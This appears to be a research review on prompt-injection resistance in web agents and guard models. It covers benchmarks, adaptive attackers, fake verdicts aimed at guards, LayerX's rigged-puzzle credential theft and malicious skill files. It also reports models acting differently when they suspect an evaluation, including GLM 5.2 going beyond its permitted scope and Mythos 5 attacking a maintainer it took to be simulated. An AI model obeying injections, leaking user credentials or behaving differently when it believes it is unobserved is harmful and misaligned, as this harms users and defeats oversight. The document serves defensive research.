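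Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The same doubt applies whenever a new model resists more injections on artificial pages than its predecessor.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found fewer signs of suspicion. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect an evaluation in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of the rest. The two groups of episodes may differ in other ways, so suspicion didn't necessarily cause the gap.

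A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces a real incident involving OpenAI's agents, the model GLM 5.2 decided that it was in a constructed test of its abilities and tried creative methods outside the permitted scope. In the original incident, which had real effects, OpenAI's agents had also recognised a well-known test environment. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer it attacked as simulated. A web agent could likewise mistake a real shop for a simulated one.

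No study found so far measures how often web agents recognise artificial pages, or whether they resist injections differently when they do. The pages do contain clues. In *BrowseSafe++*, the rewriting model replaces every real brand with an invented one, even on a "Sign in with Google" button, and some web addresses contain the word "example". A model trained on text that mentions thousands of real brands might detect that the pages are artificial because none of those brands appear.

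An agent could learn to rely on these clues. If every injection in its training appears on pages with invented brands, it may learn to be careful only on such pages. Adding invented brands to harmless pages wouldn't fully solve this, because the agent would still have no practice at resisting attacks on pages with real brands.

A company that holds the original pages could test this privately by putting the same injection on the original and rewritten versions of a page and comparing how often the agent obeys, with the same task and tools. Asking the agent afterwards whether each page seemed real would help show whether any difference arises because it recognizes the rewritten page as synthetic. Running the company's guard on the same pages would show whether the guard depends on the change in writing style.

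## How well does the training hold on unfamiliar sites and against new attacks?

A guard model or web agent may handle unfamiliar sites well and still fail against an attacker who keeps revising an injection. Most of the evidence on unfamiliar pages concerns guards, because they are easy to test on another team's dataset. The evidence for agents comes mainly from commercial models whose training data is secret.

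### A guard on another team's pages

Cao and colleagues tested their guard, WARD, and 25 other detectors on their own test set and four outside benchmarks. Popup's attacks are pop-ups that appear only in the screenshot, and EIA's are in the HTML of web forms. VPI's attacks are in forms, messages and emails, and WASP's are in posts on GitLab and Reddit. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector caught.

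| Detector | WARD-Test | Popup | EIA | VPI | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 19.4 | 0 | 94.8 | 0 | 66.7 |
| WebAgentGuard, 8B | 85.2 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 92.1 | 99.6 | 100 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 96.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 93.1 | 100 |
| WARD, 0.8B | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The BrowseSafe detector caught 19.4% of the attacks in WARD-Test, partly because it reads only HTML and some of those attacks appear only in the screenshot. For the same reason, it could not detect the Popup attacks. On EIA, where every attack is in the HTML, it caught nearly all of them. But reading only HTML can't fully explain the WARD-Test result. Even if a third of those attacks were invisible to the detector, it still missed about seven in ten of the rest.

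WARD's score on WARD-Test is the least surprising result in the table, because the same pipeline produced the training and test attacks. The test sites are new, but the attack channels and types of goal are the same as in training.

Other teams built the outside benchmarks (although VPI and WARD have the same first author), so a shared generation process doesn't directly explain WARD's results there. Those benchmarks may be easy for a capable model. Gemini 3 Flash caught 93% to 100% of the attacks with no special training. It also wrote the explanations that WARD learned to imitate, so a small guard like WARD should do well wherever Gemini does.

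Cao and colleagues don't report the reverse test, of WARD on BrowseSafe's pages. That test could be hard for WARD, because many of BrowseSafe's attacks are in HTML comments and attributes, and WARD's processing keeps only the text and tag names.

EIA, VPI and WASP supplied only attacked pages, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on all three. On 802 harmless WebArena tasks, however, WARD wrongly flagged only 0.20% to 0.35% of steps, depending on the agent and the size of the guard, compared with 5% to 14% for WebAgentGuard. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.25% gives a 50-step session about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm. The Reddit-like forum had the highest rate of any site, 1.84%, perhaps because forum posts contain so much advice. WebArena's sites are self-hosted copies, and the live web may cause more false alarms.

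### Attacks aimed at the guard

An attacker who knows that a guard will read the page can target the guard too, for instance by adding text that looks like a verdict of "harmless". When Cao and colleagues put such text in the HTML, the share of attacks caught by an early 0.8-billion-parameter version of WARD fell to 62%. They then trained the guard on 10,500 attacked pages with similar text and 10,500 harmless pages, and it caught every attack in the same test. The fake verdicts in the test had a different format from those in training, so the guard had learned more than a list of phrases.

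In the last stage of training, Gemini 3 Flash served as an adaptive attacker. It wrote an injection and, if the guard caught it, received the guard's reasoning and tried again, up to five times per page. It also kept notes on what had worked elsewhere on the same site. The guard then trained on the successful attacks by reinforcement learning, with full reward for the right label and location and half for the right label alone. The researchers repeated this three times, with different pages each time.

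They tested the result on unseen sites and allowed ten attempts per page:

| Guard | Before adaptive training | After |
|---|---|---|
| WARD, 0.8B | 28.75% | 5.62% |
| WARD, 2B | 21.88% | 3.12% |

The table shows the share of pages on which at least one attack got past the guard. The final rates were close to zero, but the attacker had only five attempts, so one with 50 or 100 would probably succeed on more pages.

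Gemini 3 Flash was the attacker in this test as well, so WARD may have learned to recognise only Gemini's style. A further test used GPT-5.1 as the attacker, on 1,700 question-answering, summarising and coding examples from the PIArena benchmark. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 46% to 92% of the time against three other defences. This is good evidence that WARD can recognise more than Gemini's style. However, Cao and colleagues give no false-positive rate for these documents, which look nothing like WARD's training pages, and a guard that flagged any unfamiliar text would also score well on this test.

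One of WARD's failures shows a limit that more training may not remove. The user wanted the first ten used city bikes in Berlin under €200 on Kleinanzeigen, a classified-ads site. The attacker added a "Smart Search" box with ten fake listings in exactly the format the user had requested, and the guard classified the page as harmless. The box contained no instructions for the agent and looked like an ordinary site feature. A guard could detect the attack only by checking whether the bikes existed, and one that flagged every helpful summary would be useless on most shopping sites.

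### Sixty-four attempts against an agent

The largest recent test of agents against an adaptive attacker is BrowseSafe-Adapt, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. It starts with an injection from *BrowseSafe++* and runs the agent in a sandbox with pages, tools, messages and invented private data. If the attack fails, one language model explains why and another revises the injection's wording, formatting or placement. The attacker gets up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded.

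| Agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

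The first column poorly predicts the second. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections almost as well as GPT-5.5 did, but it was the easiest agent to compromise once the attacker could revise them. A developer who tested only with the original injections would have rated it among the safest.

An attacker with an answer-only goal wants to change what the agent tells the user, such as which kettle to buy, while one with a state-changing goal wants the agent to do something, such as send an email. Every agent resisted state-changing goals better, with a fivefold difference for Sonnet 5. This makes sense because an agent is supposed to repeat information from the page, so a misleading answer is harder to recognise as wrong than an unrequested email. About seven in ten of the tasks had answer-only goals, so the overall figures reflect resistance to misleading answers more than resistance to theft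 of data or money.

The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks (28%), although it searched for attacks on each agent separately. Some goals may be easy to achieve, and the agents may also share weaknesses.

These results can't show how well synthetic training works, because nobody outside the companies knows what data the agents trained on. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on injections in simulated web pages, but Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 performed very differently, and they also differ in age and general ability. Whatever training these agents had, their resistance to known injections mostly didn't extend to revised ones. The original injections' low success rate is only weak evidence of training, since many real injections are crude.

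### Adding a guard

BrowseSafe-Guard is known to have been trained on *BrowseSafe++* pages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test using it to screen pages before they reached Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the guard flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page and continued.

| | Agent alone | Agent with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken by the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
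| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| State-changing goals, within 64 attempts | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Clean completion | 97.85% | 91.21% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, so it had learned to detect that kind of attack. Yet revised injections got past it and succeeded on 82.8% of tasks. The guard raised the attacker's average number of attempts from 10 to 17, but it also lowered clean completion by almost seven points. WARD, whose training included an adaptive stage that BrowseSafe-Guard's lacked, might do better, but no published test compares the two guards against the same attacker.

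The guarded agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks, so the user might well not have noticed.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most browser figures. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) quotes two of them from the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card. The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that model's system card, and the Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

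| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Browser, best of many attempts | 49.36% of scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 1.29% of scenarios |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, no added safeguards | 1 of 148 (0.68%) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Browser, no added safeguards | 10 of 110 environments (9%) |
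| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, 150 attempts | 40% of scenarios |

The benchmark from the security company Gray Swan covers prompt injection in general, not just browsing. The Gemini figure, which Damianakis and Psounis take from a Google DeepMind report, is for an agent that calls tools. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its held-out testing of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, which also covers much more than the browser. These are the nearest figures found for Google and OpenAI, and none of them measures how well Gemini 4 or GPT-6 resists prompt injection in a browser.

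The clearest comparison is between two successive models in the same test, where the rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. The fall is so large that something in the newer model's training must have worked, but it can't be credited to simulated pages in particular because Anthropic changed much else between the two models.

Opus 5's 0% is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Fable 5.1, which came out two months later, did worse on a different set of environments, although *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card, says resistance to indirect injections had improved. The September test may have been harder. Fable models may also be slightly easier to attack, since Fable 5 scored 2.8% on the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 2.0% for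 Opus 5.

Anthropic measured the often-quoted 1% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 a year ago, in November 2025. It had new safeguards in place and gave an internal attacker 100 attempts per environment.

In the same test, Sonnet 4.5's rate without safeguards was 13.8%, far below the 49.36% in the table. The 13.8% is a share of individual attacks and the 49.36% is a share of scenarios, which could explain most of the gap, though the tests may differ in other ways.

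### Six browsers and a rigged puzzle

Laboratory tests cover only the attacks their designers thought of. In June 2026 the security company LayerX tried a different attack on six AI browsers and browser plugins, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attack worked.

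LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two being five. Once the agent had accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, the game's instructions sent it to another page to copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's private code repository, which held dummy login credentials. All six agents tested copied the credentials and passed them on, and none flagged the theft as a violation of its rules.

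This technique is scenario framing in the PIAtlas taxonomy. The whole site was hostile, like the one that sold the fake $3 licence. Training on honest pages with one planted review doesn't prepare an agent for that.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The other three companies didn't reply.

The test is valuable because it used finished products, with whatever safeguards their makers had added. But it demonstrated only one attack, which LayerX had developed until it worked, so it gives no success rate. It also came before Opus 5 and doesn't contradict that model's 0%.

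### 793 episodes with hand-written attacks

Saban's own experiment suggests the opposite. Saban built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and hand-wrote 56 attack templates from descriptions in earlier papers. On multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 attacks, which puts the true success rate for attacks of this kind below about 2.6%.

The study's 793 episodes are weaker evidence than they seem, because 564 were single-step tests on two older models. About 6.5% of attacks in those tests succeeded, mainly by claiming that the task was already done. The count of 140 also excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Both newer models had stopped early on that task after an attack, and including it gives 2 successes in 158.

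Saban argues that the resistance comes from the models' training, since it persisted even when the system prompt told the agent to follow any instructions on the page. That is plausible, but the test on Sonnet 4.6 had only 24 episodes spread over four prompts.

A small automated attacker also failed in all 100 attempts. It added random strings of text to the templates and had five tries at each combination of task and template, so it was far weaker than the trained attackers described earlier. Saban concludes that the high success rates in other papers come from wording discovered by reinforcement learning. BrowseSafe-Adapt suggests that an attacker doesn't need reinforcement learning. Its prompted models rewrote injections in response to feedback and broke 65% of tasks on GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one Saban tested, so feedback and more attempts may be enough.

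The same two models did much worse as coding agents. Saban gave them malicious skill files, which are instructions that a user installs for the agent to follow. The best hand-written attack succeeded in 40 of 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The other two attacks failed in all 80 of their runs on Sonnet 4.6, so the 33% average success rate on that model comes entirely from one attack.

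Saban takes this as evidence that resistance learned in the browser doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an agent is supposed to follow instructions in a skill file but not in a product review. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model with a good browser score is safe elsewhere.

Saban also checked whether other researchers could reproduce six earlier attack papers, which reported success rates of up to 98%. Saban says four of the six tested a model that is no longer available and didn't release the exact attack text. The accompanying table differs, listing only two papers as not reproducible and the other four as reproducible in part or only through a released attacker model. In either case, nobody can fully repeat most of these results, and a low score on hand-written imitations doesn't show that the original attacks would fail today.

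### Why these figures can't be ranked

It would be easy to put all these percentages in one list, with Opus 5 at the top and Kimi K2 at the bottom. The list would mean very little, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD's adaptive test | Gemini 3 Flash, with the guard's reasoning | 10 per page | Attack gets past the guard |
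| BrowseSafe-Adapt | Prompted models, with feedback on each failure | 64 per task | Agent gives the attacker's answer or changes the state |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Program that combines known techniques | 100 per environment | Share of single attacks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacker | 150 per scenario | Any success in the scenario |
| Saban, browser tasks | Hand-written templates | One per episode | Agent carries out the injected request |
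| LayerX | One purpose-built site | Not counted | Agent passes on credentials |

An agent's measured resistance to attack can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attacker succeeded on 4% of tasks at the first attempt, 79% within eight and 94% within 64, with the same Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent and the same tasks throughout.

The goal matters nearly as much, as the gap between Sonnet 5's two rates shows. Safeguards around the model can lower the figure further, and only some published results include them.

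Changes over time are just as easy to misread. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 79% of tasks, while in tests by Damianakis and Psounis, none of four adaptive attackers succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios on Haiku 5.5. The newer model is probably more resistant, but the second test used tool-calling tasks and different attackers, and counted results differently, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the model.

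### The missing experiment

None of this shows which kind of synthetic page produces the most resistant web agent. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one agent on different synthetic data and test them on live sites. *AdvSim2Real* moved its agent from a simulator to a real browser but tested it there without injections.

Cao and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they tested guards trained on recorded pages, replica platforms or both. The table gives the percentage of attacks that the 0.8-billion-parameter version caught on two of the outside benchmarks.

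| Training pages | Popup | VPI |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages only | 100 | 76.5 |
| Replica platforms only | 81.2 | 99.4 |
| Both | 99.7 | 98.7 |

Agents trained on only one kind of page might have similar gaps.

For an agent, the experiment could compare five copies of an open-weight model. One would train only on ordinary tasks. The other four would each train on a different kind of page: template pages, pages written by a language model, coded copies of real sites, or pages simulated by a web world model. All five would get the same number of tasks, and these four would also get the same injections, so that only their pages differed. Each version would need several training runs.

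Researchers can limit the risk of testing on live sites by having a program in their own browser insert the injection as the page loads, so no other visitor receives it, and by giving the agent test accounts with no real money. The same page without the insertion serves as the control. The attacks should include a fixed set and an adaptive attacker that took no part in the training, and researchers should report the number of attempts. Damianakis and Psounis list as future work a related experiment in which defenders would train on injections from different attackers with equal budgets.

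The number of runs required is probably one reason nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 5%, researchers would need about 435 attacked tasks and as many control runs for each version of the agent. Live sites also change from week to week, so all five versions would have to run at the same time.
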